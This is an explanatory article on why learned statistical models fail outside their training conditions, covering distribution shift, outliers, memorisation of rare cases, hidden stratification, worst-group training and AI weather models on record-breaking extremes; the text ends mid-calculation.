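# Limits on the robustness of learned statistical models: outliers, biased training data and unmeasured context

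## What is a learned statistical model, and what would make it robust?

A learned statistical model is a rule for predicting an outcome, with parameters fitted to past examples. Learned models range from regression formulas with a few coefficients to neural networks with billions of parameters. Banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, courts whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals whether a patient is about to get worse. A model can predict well on average and still fail on rare cases, reproduce biases in its training data, and fail to account for facts that nobody recorded. These weaknesses have different causes, and more data fixes only some of them.

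A hypothetical hospital wants an early warning when patients in its emergency department are likely to deteriorate, meaning die or go to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, staff record age, vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation) and a panel of blood tests. These are the features, $X$. Staff also record the label, $Y$, which is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 otherwise. The hospital has $X$ and $Y$ for 60,000 past visits. It wants a function $f$ that estimates a newly arrived patient's probability of deterioration from their features.

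### Fitting and testing

To fit $f$, the developer first chooses a loss, a number that grows with the size of a mistake. Squared loss, $(Y - f(X))^2$, is the easiest to analyse. If the model gives a patient a probability of 0.2 and the patient deteriorates, the loss is 0.64; if the patient recovers, it is 0.04. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ past visits as small as possible:

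$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2$$

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk. It is a proxy for the quantity the hospital cares about, the expected loss on future patients.

Under squared loss, the ideal $f$ predicts the average outcome among cases with the same value of $X$, as Shalizi (2016) derives in *Regression*. With a yes/no label, that average is the proportion of those patients who deteriorate. Fitting $f$ therefore means estimating a proportion for every possible combination of features. Twenty features cut into three bands each give about 3.5 billion combinations, so with 60,000 visits, almost every combination has no data. The fitting method has to estimate the missing proportions from other patients, using some assumption, such as that risk changes smoothly with heart rate. *A Brief Introduction to Machine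 Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the usual name for the whole set of such assumptions, inductive bias, and explains why they are unavoidable. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no method can learn a rule that carries over to unseen cases without assumptions about how the data arise.

A flexible enough model can reach a low average loss on the 60,000 visits by memorising them, so a low loss proves little by itself. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, describes the standard procedure. The developer randomly divides the data into training, validation and test sets, fits candidate models on the training set, adjusts their settings on the validation set, and uses the test set only at the end, to estimate the error on new cases.

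Suppose the hospital holds back 10,000 visits from training and the model does as well on these as on the rest. That is real evidence that it has learned something more general than a list of past patients. But all the visits were to the same hospital in the same years, the same laboratory ran the blood tests, and the same staff coded the outcomes. The test therefore measures how well the model would do on more patients like these.

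### Distribution shift and robustness

The theory behind held-out testing usually assumes that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution (the independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d.", assumption). Textbook writers know this is a simplification. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* discusses how populations change over time and depend on place and social context, but then largely sets these problems aside, as learning theory commonly does.

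The training distribution $P$ covers both the population of past patients and the process by which the hospital recorded them, and $Q$ is the distribution of cases in use. Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of features and labels differs between $P$ and $Q$, a definition that Groh (2022) takes from earlier work in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes while the relation between features and outcome stays the same, as when a nursing home opens nearby and the average patient is now older. Concept drift is a change in that relation while the mix stays the same, for example because a new treatment has lowered the risk that goes with a given blood result. Groh notes that most real shifts combine both. He also complains that these terms describe a symptom, since a difference between two datasets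 comes from how people created, collected and curated them. That seems right, and it matters in practice because a hospital about to replace its blood analyser can expect a shift before it shows up in any statistic.

People often call a model robust without saying what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote's remedy is to make every such claim name four things. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over a domain $D$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

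$$d\big(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D$$

where $d$ measures distance and $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$. Their running case is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The target there might be the model's accuracy, the modifier the source of the images, the domain a list of X-ray machines, and the tolerance three percentage points (the figure is only an illustration). The model is robust in this sense if its accuracy on images from every machine on the list stays within three points of its accuracy on the original test images.

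Under this definition, one machine on the list that breaks the limit is enough to disprove the claim of robustness, however few hospitals own it, because every change in the domain counts equally. The claim doesn't cover machines off the list. Freiesleben and Grote think it makes little sense to ask for robustness to everything, since for any model there is some distribution on which its performance drops. They also treat a good held-out score as necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. Without that requirement, a model that guesses at random would count as robust because it is equally bad on every machine.

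Read literally, the definition means that a model whose accuracy jumped on a new machine would not count as robust, because a distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt the definition so that only a fall in performance below the permitted level counts as a failure, which is the version a hospital would want. For the emergency department, a usable claim might be that average squared error rises by no more than 0.01 when the laboratory changes its analyser.

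### Where the error in use comes from

Let $m_P(X)$ be the average outcome among patients with features $X$ in the training distribution, and $m_Q(X)$ the same average in use. One convention helps with faulty records. Under $P$, $Y$ stands for whatever the hospital wrote down; under $Q$, it stands for what really happens to the patient. The expected squared error in use is then

$$E_Q\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E_Q\big[\mathrm{Var}_Q(Y \mid X)\big] + E_Q\big[(m_Q(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

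where $E_Q$ is an average over cases in use and $\mathrm{Var}_Q(Y \mid X)$ is the variance of outcomes among patients with identical features. To derive it, write $Y - f(X)$ as $(Y - m_Q(X)) + (m_Q(X) - f(X))$ and square. This gives the two squares on the right and a product of the two brackets. The product averages to zero, because among patients with the same $X$ the second bracket is a constant, while the first averages to zero by the definition of $m_Q$. Shalizi does this for a single distribution. Nothing in the argument changes when the model comes from $P$ and the patients from $Q$.

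The gap between the right average and the model's prediction splits once more:

$$m_Q(X) - f(X) = \underbrace{\big(m_Q(X) - m_P(X)\big)}_{\text{data gap}} + \underbrace{\big(m_P(X) - f(X)\big)}_{\text{fit gap}}$$

**The variance, $\mathrm{Var}_Q(Y \mid X)$, measures how much $Y$ still varies once the features $X$ are known.** If 16% of patients with identical recorded measures deteriorate, the best prediction for each of them is 0.16, and the remaining variance is $0.16 \times 0.84 = 0.1344$. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), a sociological study, calls this component irreducible error because no change of algorithm lowers it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) restates the point as a bound on any predictor of $Y$ from $X$, "human or machine".

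The bound applies only to a predictor that has $X$ alone. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible" because a richer set of measurements might predict what one set cannot. Suppose an unrecorded fact divides the patients above into two equal halves, with risks of 4% and 28%. Knowing that fact reduces the variance from 0.1344 to 0.12, an improvement of about a tenth in squared error. But the difference between a 4% and a 28% risk may decide whether a patient gets a monitored bed or stays in the waiting room, so average squared error can be a poor guide to how much a missing fact matters.

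**The data gap, $m_Q - m_P$, is the error due to biased or outdated data.** It is the difference between the proportion of patients who deteriorate when the model is in use and the proportion who deteriorate in the records. A new treatment can create this gap, and so can routinely leaving certain deteriorations out of the records. Adding more records from the same source does not reduce it.

**The fit gap, $m_P - f$, tends to be largest where examples are few.** Shalizi gives the simplest example, an average over $n$ similar and independent cases, whose squared error is typically about the variance divided by $n$. If the true risk in the training distribution is 10%, the variance is 0.09. The estimate will then typically be off by about one percentage point with 900 similar patients, and by about ten with nine. A gap can also arise because the model has the wrong form, as when a straight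 line is fitted to a curved relation and misses in places however many patients there are.

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Lundberg and colleagues use "learning error" to mean the distance between $f$ and the right average. They point out that more cases reduce learning error but do not change the variance within groups. More features reduce that variance but may increase learning error, because the number of distinct combinations grows exponentially. The task they studied had 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases.

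It would be convenient if the data gap and the fit gap simply added up after squaring. They don't, because squaring the sum produces a cross term:

$$(m_Q - f)^2 = (m_Q - m_P)^2 + (m_P - f)^2 + 2\,(m_Q - m_P)(m_P - f)$$

This product need not average to zero. Suppose 16% of a group of patients deteriorate, but the records show only 10% because staff lost track of patients who moved to another hospital. The group is small, so the fitting method also draws on data from sicker patients and predicts 0.13. The data gap is $+0.06$ and the fit gap is $-0.03$, so they partly cancel, leaving a squared gap in use of 0.0009. Now the hospital collects many more records with the same fault and refits the model. The prediction moves to 0.10, matching the records, and the squared gap in use quadruples to 0.0036.

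The held-out score would have improved in the meantime. On held-out data, $P$ replaces $Q$ in the formula, so the data gap is zero, whatever its size in the emergency department. A held-out test measures the sum of the variance and the squared fit gap, averaged over the old mix of patients. If the new mix includes more patients of the kinds the model fits badly, the average in use can rise even when $m_Q$ and $m_P$ agree everywhere.

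*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a related split to diagnose why a model performs worse in use than in training. It attributes the drop to three things: a larger share of cases that were familiar but hard, a changed relation between features and outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in training. If the hard but familiar cases have multiplied, a developer can reweight the old data to resemble the new population. A changed relation may require fresh labels or additional features, and new kinds of case require examples of those kinds. The method compares the old and new relations only over cases common to both distributions, and the formula here has the same restriction. Where the training distribution contains no patients of a given kind, $m_P(X)$ is undefined, so the total gap $m_Q(X) - f(X)$ still exists but cannot be divided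 into a data gap and a fit gap.

Every term in the formula is also an average over patients, so a group that makes up one visit in a thousand adds only 0.00025 to the expected squared error, even if the prediction is wrong by 0.5 for everyone in it.

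## How do outliers and rare cases cause errors?

A faulty record in a hospital's training data can distort a model's predictions for other patients. The model may also make errors on a real but unusual patient because it learned from few similar ones. Protecting against the first problem can worsen the second, because the usual method is to give less weight to points far from the rest, and some of those points may be the hospital's only examples of a rare kind of patient.

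### How one bad record distorts a fit

Suppose a laboratory tests the same blood sample ten times for haemoglobin and gets 10.00 grams per decilitre every time, but somebody leaves out the decimal point in the tenth entry and types 1000. The mean of the ten entries is $(9 \times 10 + 1{,}000)/10 = 109$. The median, the middle value when the entries are sorted, is still 10.

The mean of the readings $y_i$ is the number $c$ that minimises the squared loss $\sum_i (y_i - c)^2$. The derivative is zero when $\sum_i (y_i - c) = 0$, so each reading pulls $c$ towards itself in proportion to its distance. At $c = 10$, the nine correct readings of 10 exert no pull, while the typo of 1000 pulls with a force of 990. The forces balance only at $c = 109$, where the nine correct readings pull down by 99 each and the typo pulls up by 891. With absolute loss, $|y_i - c|$, every reading pulls equally hard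 however far away it is, and the median minimises the total.

Frank Hampel introduced a measure of this weakness, the breakdown point, in his 1968 doctoral thesis. David Donoho and Peter Huber later defined it for finite samples as the smallest share of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is one tenth for the mean of ten readings, one millionth for the mean of a million, and about one half for the median. No estimator that shifts along with the data can do better than the median, because once half the readings are bad, there is no way to tell from the data which half is good.

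The median pays for its protection when the data are clean. On a large sample from a bell curve its variance is about 57% higher than the mean's, because it uses only the order of the readings. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed a compromise. With $r$ for the distance between a reading and the estimate, the Huber loss is

$$L_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta |r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |r| > \delta \end{cases}$$

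Huber loss behaves like squared loss close to the estimate. Beyond a distance of $\delta$ it grows linearly, which limits how much any one reading can affect the estimate. With $\delta = 1$, the estimate $c$ for the ten haemoglobin readings satisfies $9(c - 10) = 1$, so it is about 10.11, and it would be the same if the mistyped reading were a million instead of a thousand. A very large $\delta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives an estimate close to the median. The loss is still used in deep learning. For example, *Automatic diagnosis of retention pseudocyst in the maxillary sinus on panoramic radiographs* uses it as one of the two loss functions for its detector, which finds the air spaces beside the nose on dental X-rays.

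In the previous section's emergency department example, the label is always 0 or 1, so a typo cannot make it extreme. Extreme values occur in the features, where the Huber loss helps less. When a straight line predicts deterioration from heart rate alone, each patient's influence on the slope is the prediction error multiplied by the difference between that patient's heart rate and the average. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute, mistyping one 80 as 8,000 among 60,000 visits can reduce the slope fitted under squared loss by nearly three quarters. The Huber loss caps the error but not the heart-rate difference, so it reduces the damage from this typo, though a larger one can still ruin the fit.

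It takes much less work to reject impossible values at entry, such as a heart rate of 8,000 beats per minute. Records with extreme but possible values are harder to handle.

### Why discounting distant points is risky

Damaged muscle releases the enzyme creatine kinase into the blood. A typical reading might be 100 units per litre, but large-scale muscle breakdown can raise it above 10,000. If nine patients have readings of 100 and a tenth has 10,000, the median is 100 and the Huber estimate is barely different. Both estimates would be the same if the tenth reading were a typo, because both methods respond only to a reading's distance from the rest. This makes them suitable for describing a typical patient but very poor for a warning system, since the tenth patient may be about to go into kidney failure.

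A flexible model can give the tenth patient a separate prediction without changing the other nine. This is memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that deep networks typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even on tasks where they get only 50 to 80% of new cases right. His explanation is that a model that does not memorise loses accuracy on rare cases. By contrast, textbooks usually present memorisation as the opposite of learning and recommend regularisation, a penalty on complexity that makes a model less likely to fit one stray point.

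### Feldman's long-tail theorem

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, camera angle and whether the bird is in foliage or in the sky. Each subpopulation has one correct label and a frequency $\alpha$, which is its share of all cases. The learning method has no access to the frequencies of particular subpopulations. At most, it has information about how frequencies are distributed overall, for example that the distribution is "long-tailed", with a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones. Some of the $n$ training examples will be the only one from their subpopulation, and Feldman calls these singletons.

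Fitting a singleton is useful to the extent that more cases of the same kind will arrive later. A subpopulation with frequency $\alpha$ has probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ of appearing exactly once among $n$ examples. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{E\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{E\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

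Here the averages run over the possible frequencies, and the factor $n$ cancels. In Feldman's model the frequencies are independent of the labels, so an example's label carries no hint of how common its subpopulation is. Each singleton that the trained model gets wrong therefore adds $\tau_1$, on average, to the error on new cases. This gives the central inequality:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons not fitted})$$

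The lowest achievable error is above zero because any method has to guess the labels of subpopulations that never appeared in training. The full theorem adds similar terms for examples that appeared twice, three times and so on.

The error added by not fitting singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations, depends on the tail of the frequency distribution. Feldman considers a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted adds at least about $0.47/n$ to the error, where $n$ is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a model that only guesses on singletons still gets a tenth of them right, so the extra error is about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or seven percentage points. The lowest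 achievable error in that setting is about 15%.

Feldman compares his result with standard theory using a simpler distribution, which shows why the model can't fit only the useful singletons. Half of all cases come from subpopulations with frequency $1/n$, and half from far rarer ones with frequency $1/n^2$. With $n = 10{,}000$, there are 5,000 subpopulations that each supply one case in ten thousand, and 50 million that each supply one in a hundred million. The training data will contain about 1,840 singletons from the more common subpopulations and about 5,000 from the rarer ones. Memorising the 5,000 is almost useless, because cases from their subpopulations will hardly ever appear again. The subpopulations that supplied the other 1,840 make up about 18% of all future cases. With two equally likely labels, guessing on those cases instead of remembering the labels would add about nine percentage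 points of error. But all 6,840 examples appear only once in the training data, so the only way to be sure of fitting the useful ones is to fit them all.

The same argument applies to some mislabelled examples. If a mislabelled patient belongs to a group with hundreds of others, the mistake can be detected from their labels, and memorising it would do harm. If the patient is the only one of their kind, there is nothing to compare the label with. Feldman shows that fitting the label is still the best policy as long as it is more likely to be right than any alternative. Not fitting it then increases the expected error by $\tau_1$ multiplied by the margin of confidence in the label. For a yes/no label that is right with probability 0.9, the margin is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so errors in the records weaken the case for memorising only slightly.

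Regularisation, model compression and training under differential privacy (a guarantee that no single record changes the result much) all limit memorisation. If Feldman is right, all three should reduce accuracy, and reduce it more for small groups. He calculates the effect for two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations in ten classes, where one group supplies 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. A moderate limit on memorisation adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the large group and about 3.5 in the small one. A hospital that adopts private training could therefore make its model less accurate mainly for patients from minority groups.

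The result depends on some of the data coming from subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman proves that if the distribution has a wide enough gap around that frequency, so that every subpopulation is either well represented or extremely rare, ignoring singletons adds negligible error. The result also depends on whether fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. He shows that it does for nearest-neighbour methods when subpopulations form tight clusters, and for certain linear classifiers when there are many more features than examples. He argues that this is likely for deep networks but does not prove it.

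The theorem's assumption that each subpopulation has one correct label is reasonable for birds, but it is the assumption that fits the emergency department worst. Patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose 16% of a rare kind of patient deteriorate, and the only one in the training data did. Memorising "will deteriorate" would give an expected squared error of 0.84 on future patients of that kind, compared with 0.1344 for the correct prediction of 0.16. Feldman's condition on noisy labels already excludes this patient, because the recorded outcome is not the most likely one. The theorem therefore strongly supports memorising rare cases in tasks like reading X-rays, where the lesion is either present or absent, but supports it less strongly in forecasting.

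### Testing the theorem on images

Feldman's theorem concerns an idealised distribution that nobody can observe directly. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested its predictions on standard image datasets. They measured the memorisation of a training example by taking the probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly and subtracting the probability that a model trained without it does. An example that models label correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it scores 0.75.

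Doing this directly would mean removing each of 50,000 images in turn and retraining enough times to average out chance, which would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training data of some models but not others, so the same models could be used for every image. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections.

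On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is small but notable, because the high-scoring set included mislabelled and meaningless images whose removal should not have lowered accuracy. Memorisation played a much smaller part on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, as the theory predicts.

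The theorem also implies that single training examples should matter for particular new cases. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

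These 1,462 images are only 2.9% of the test set. Feldman and Zhang's thresholds are strict and will miss weaker effects, so the count covers only clear cases, not everything that memorisation contributes. It does establish that the mechanism operates in real networks, but we can't tell from image benchmarks how much it matters for blood tests and vital signs.

The experiments also don't solve the problem of telling useful singletons from useless ones. Feldman and Zhang found that the highly memorised images included unusual but correct examples as well as outliers and labelling mistakes. In a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise research on trustworthy models for still confusing these two kinds of example, so that methods meant to suppress noise also discard rare cases that matter for fairness. They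 describe a proposal by Carlini and colleagues to separate the two using additional measures, such as whether several trained models agree about an example. Such measures use the content of an image, which Feldman's basic model omits, so his theorem doesn't rule them out. In a hospital, staff can also check the patient's chart, though this is slower.

### How an average hides failure

Once a model is in use, the question is whether anybody will notice that it fails on rare cases. Overall accuracy is the accuracy in each group weighted by the group's share of patients. Suppose 1% of patients are atypical, and the model is right for 96% of the others but only 40% of these. Overall accuracy is

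$$0.99 \times 0.96 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.9544$$

or 95.4%. If the model had done as well on atypical patients as on everyone else, the figure would have been 96%. On the hospital's 10,000 held-out visits, chance alone moves the overall figure by about 0.4 points in either direction, so a gap of 0.6 points is easy to overlook.

Ranking models by average accuracy can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Suppose a competing model is right for 95.5% of ordinary patients and 80% of atypical ones. It makes a third as many mistakes on atypical patients as the first model, but its overall accuracy is 95.3%, and a hospital that ranks models by overall accuracy will reject it. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the difference, though not very precisely, because 10,000 visits include only about 100 atypical patients, and an accuracy of 40% measured on 100 patients has a margin of error of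 about ten percentage points either way. A group that makes up one visit in a thousand would provide only ten patients to test on.

Class imbalance, where one label is much more common than another, makes this worse because it pushes the mistakes in one direction. Suppose 1% of X-rays show a certain lesion, and a faint shadow is 20 times as likely on an X-ray with the lesion as on one without. The odds that a shadow means a lesion are then $20 \times 1$ to $1 \times 99$, a probability of about 17%. A model that outputs the more probable answer will output "no lesion" for these shadows. It will be right about five times out of six, but it will miss every lesion that shows only as a faint shadow. If missing a lesion is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the model should instead flag any X-ray where the probability of a lesion is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, which includes these. Some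 failures on rare classes therefore come from a poorly chosen threshold, which is easier to change than retraining the model.

Other errors are failures of learning. *Segmentation-Based Multi-Class Detection and Radiographic Charting of Periodontal and Restorative Conditions* describes a network that marks several dental conditions on X-rays. Most of its errors in the least common classes were missed findings, which the study attributes to class imbalance. That is plausible, but the network also had trouble with lesions that resemble their neighbours, and it did well on bone loss, which has a distinct outline. Comparing classes cannot show how much of the difficulty came from rarity and how much from appearance.

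### Hidden stratification

Class imbalance is visible in the labels, but a rare kind of case may be hidden inside a large class, with no label of its own. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For example, a radiograph labelled "abnormal" may show a fracture, a metal implant or a worn joint, and a model can detect one of these well and another poorly while still having a good overall score for "abnormal".

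The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a public collection of bone X-rays, a model that separated normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. Hardware is bright and has sharp edges, while joints range gradually from healthy to worn.

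Their best-known example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, and 0.77 for those who did not. The drain is the treatment, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. It did worse on patients without a drain partly because it used the drain as a shortcut, so rarity alone does not explain the gap. Across their experiments, relative differences in performance exceeded 20% on clinically important subsets.

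Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find subgroups on which a model performs poorly. An expert can list likely subgroups and label them in the test set, which is reliable for the subgroups the expert thinks of. A reviewer can look for patterns in the model's mistakes. A program can cluster the images by similarity and compare error rates between clusters, which takes little effort but finds only subgroups whose images the program can separate. None of these methods guarantees a complete list, so failing to find a weak subgroup doesn't prove that the model has none.

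### Training for the worst group

If the groups are known, a developer can change the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method that minimises the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

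where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. A group with 1% of the patients now counts as much as any other, and if it has the highest loss, training concentrates on it until another group is worse.

Training a large neural network to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group may, on its own, change very little. Such a network can fit every training case, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves almost nothing to correct in the worst one. The failure appears only on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed much stronger regularisation than usual, through a heavier penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early, so that the network could no longer fit every training case.

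One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. The network was right for about 41% of blond men after either ordinary training or worst-group training without the stronger penalty, and for about 38% after ordinary training with the stronger penalty. Worst-group training with the stronger penalty raised this to about 87%, while average accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point.

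This result only appears to contradict Feldman, who argues that limits on memorisation hurt small groups. The 38% figure is consistent with his argument, since a penalty under an average goal reduces accuracy on the small group first. The difference lies in the number of examples. The training set has more than a thousand blond men, enough to learn what blond hair looks like on a man, but a network can avoid learning this by memorising each man separately. The penalty prevents that memorisation, and the worst-group goal directs the network's limited flexibility to this group. With a single example, there is no general pattern to learn, so the network can only memorise it.

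Worst-group training has two weaknesses that stronger regularisation does not fix. It needs a group label for each training case, so it cannot directly protect a subpopulation that nobody has identified. Also, a high loss does not always mean that the model could do better. If one group's outcomes are close to a coin toss, its squared loss cannot fall much below 0.25, and training may keep favouring that group over others whose predictions could improve. Wrongly recorded outcomes have the same effect. Some methods avoid the need for group labels by giving extra weight to any case with a high loss, whereas the Huber loss limits the influence of such cases. Mistyped records and patients from an overlooked subpopulation can both have high losses, so the choice between these approaches depends on which is more common.

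Developers can instead rebalance the data, either by discarding cases from large groups until all groups are the same size or by keeping every case and giving more weight to those in small groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared these methods with more elaborate ones, including worst-group training, on the usual benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022). Simple balancing did about as well, trained faster and had no extra settings to adjust. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between finished models than for training them. This helps hospitals, because labelling the groups in a few thousand validation cases takes far less work than labelling them in the whole archive.

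Balancing also has drawbacks. If 600 of the 60,000 visits are atypical, cutting the data to equal groups leaves only 1,200 visits. Weighting keeps all of them, but in a network that fits all its training data it has the same problem as worst-group training, because a loss of zero stays zero under any weight. Balancing the labels also distorts the predicted risks. If 5% of patients deteriorate and the developer balances the data to half and half, the odds rise by a factor of 19, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about 68%. The predictions stay too high unless the developer divides the predicted odds by 19.

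None of these methods adds information about rare patients. Estimating a 10% risk to within about one percentage point took 900 similar patients in the previous section. If a kind of patient accounts for one visit in a thousand, collecting that many takes 900,000 visits, fifteen times the hospital's records. Other hospitals could supply the cases sooner, but they have different analysers and coding staff, so using their records may shrink the fit gap but create a new data gap.

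## What happens when a case is more extreme than anything in the training data?

To forecast a day hotter than any in its training data, a model has to extrapolate, which means extending a pattern beyond the values in that data. A rare patient usually doesn't require this, because their temperature and blood pressure still fall within the range that a hospital has recorded. The data alone can't determine how to extend the pattern. A straight line and a curve that levels off may fit past temperatures equally well and still give predictions for the next record that differ by several degrees.

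Weather forecasting is a good place to study this problem because forecasters have both learned models and models built on physical equations, and can check within days which forecast was closer. In 2026, two groups of researchers compared the two kinds of model on record-breaking weather and reached opposite conclusions.

### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

Both kinds of model start from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere on a grid. A weather centre makes it by combining observations with a recent forecast. The physics-based model in the dispute is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It solves equations for how air moves and exchanges heat and moisture, in short time steps on a grid with a spacing of about 9 km. The underlying laws, such as conservation of energy, are the same at 45 °C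 as at 25 °C. Some processes, such as individual clouds, are too small for the grid, so HRES uses approximate formulas for them.

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the two most recent states. It then feeds its output back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Pangu-Weather predicts the next state from the current one alone, according to Google Research. These networks and a third, Fuxi, learned from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, and contain no explicit physical laws.

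### The test on records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared these three networks with HRES. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. A heat record was any temperature above the highest value for that cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, and they defined cold and wind records similarly. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events was far smaller, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

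On all the data for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it is for). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three networks beat HRES on wind. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind alone, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest at short lead times. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

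The networks mostly underestimated how extreme the records were. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they forecast too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit.

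### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcome can reward bad forecasts. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well on a test restricted to days when records occurred, because the test would leave out all the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because an honest forecaster facing such a test has a reason to exaggerate.

Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether HRES was simply forecasting extremes everywhere. The errors on all data show that it was not. They also compared precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. A model can raise its recall by forecasting higher temperatures everywhere, but this also produces more false alarms. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast.

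In their most direct check, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, keeping only those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. False alarms now counted against a model. HRES still had smaller errors, although this sample was much smaller than the original.

### The reply: an average mutes extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was unfair for another reason. As the first section explained, the ideal prediction under squared loss is the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the features. HRES instead forecasts one physically possible course of the weather. When the future is uncertain, the average is less extreme than many of the possible outcomes, so a network trained on squared error will understate extremes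 even if it has learned perfectly.

A small calculation shows how much this can explain. Suppose July afternoons at some location average 25 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The only feature, $X$, is a physics model's forecast, which equals the true temperature $Y$ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If both the temperature and the error follow bell curves, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is

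$$E[Y \mid X] = 25 + 0.8\,(X - 25)$$

The factor 0.8 is $16/(16+4)$, the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from the weather rather than forecast error. Shrinking the forecast towards 25 °C this way reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 2.0 to 1.8 °C.

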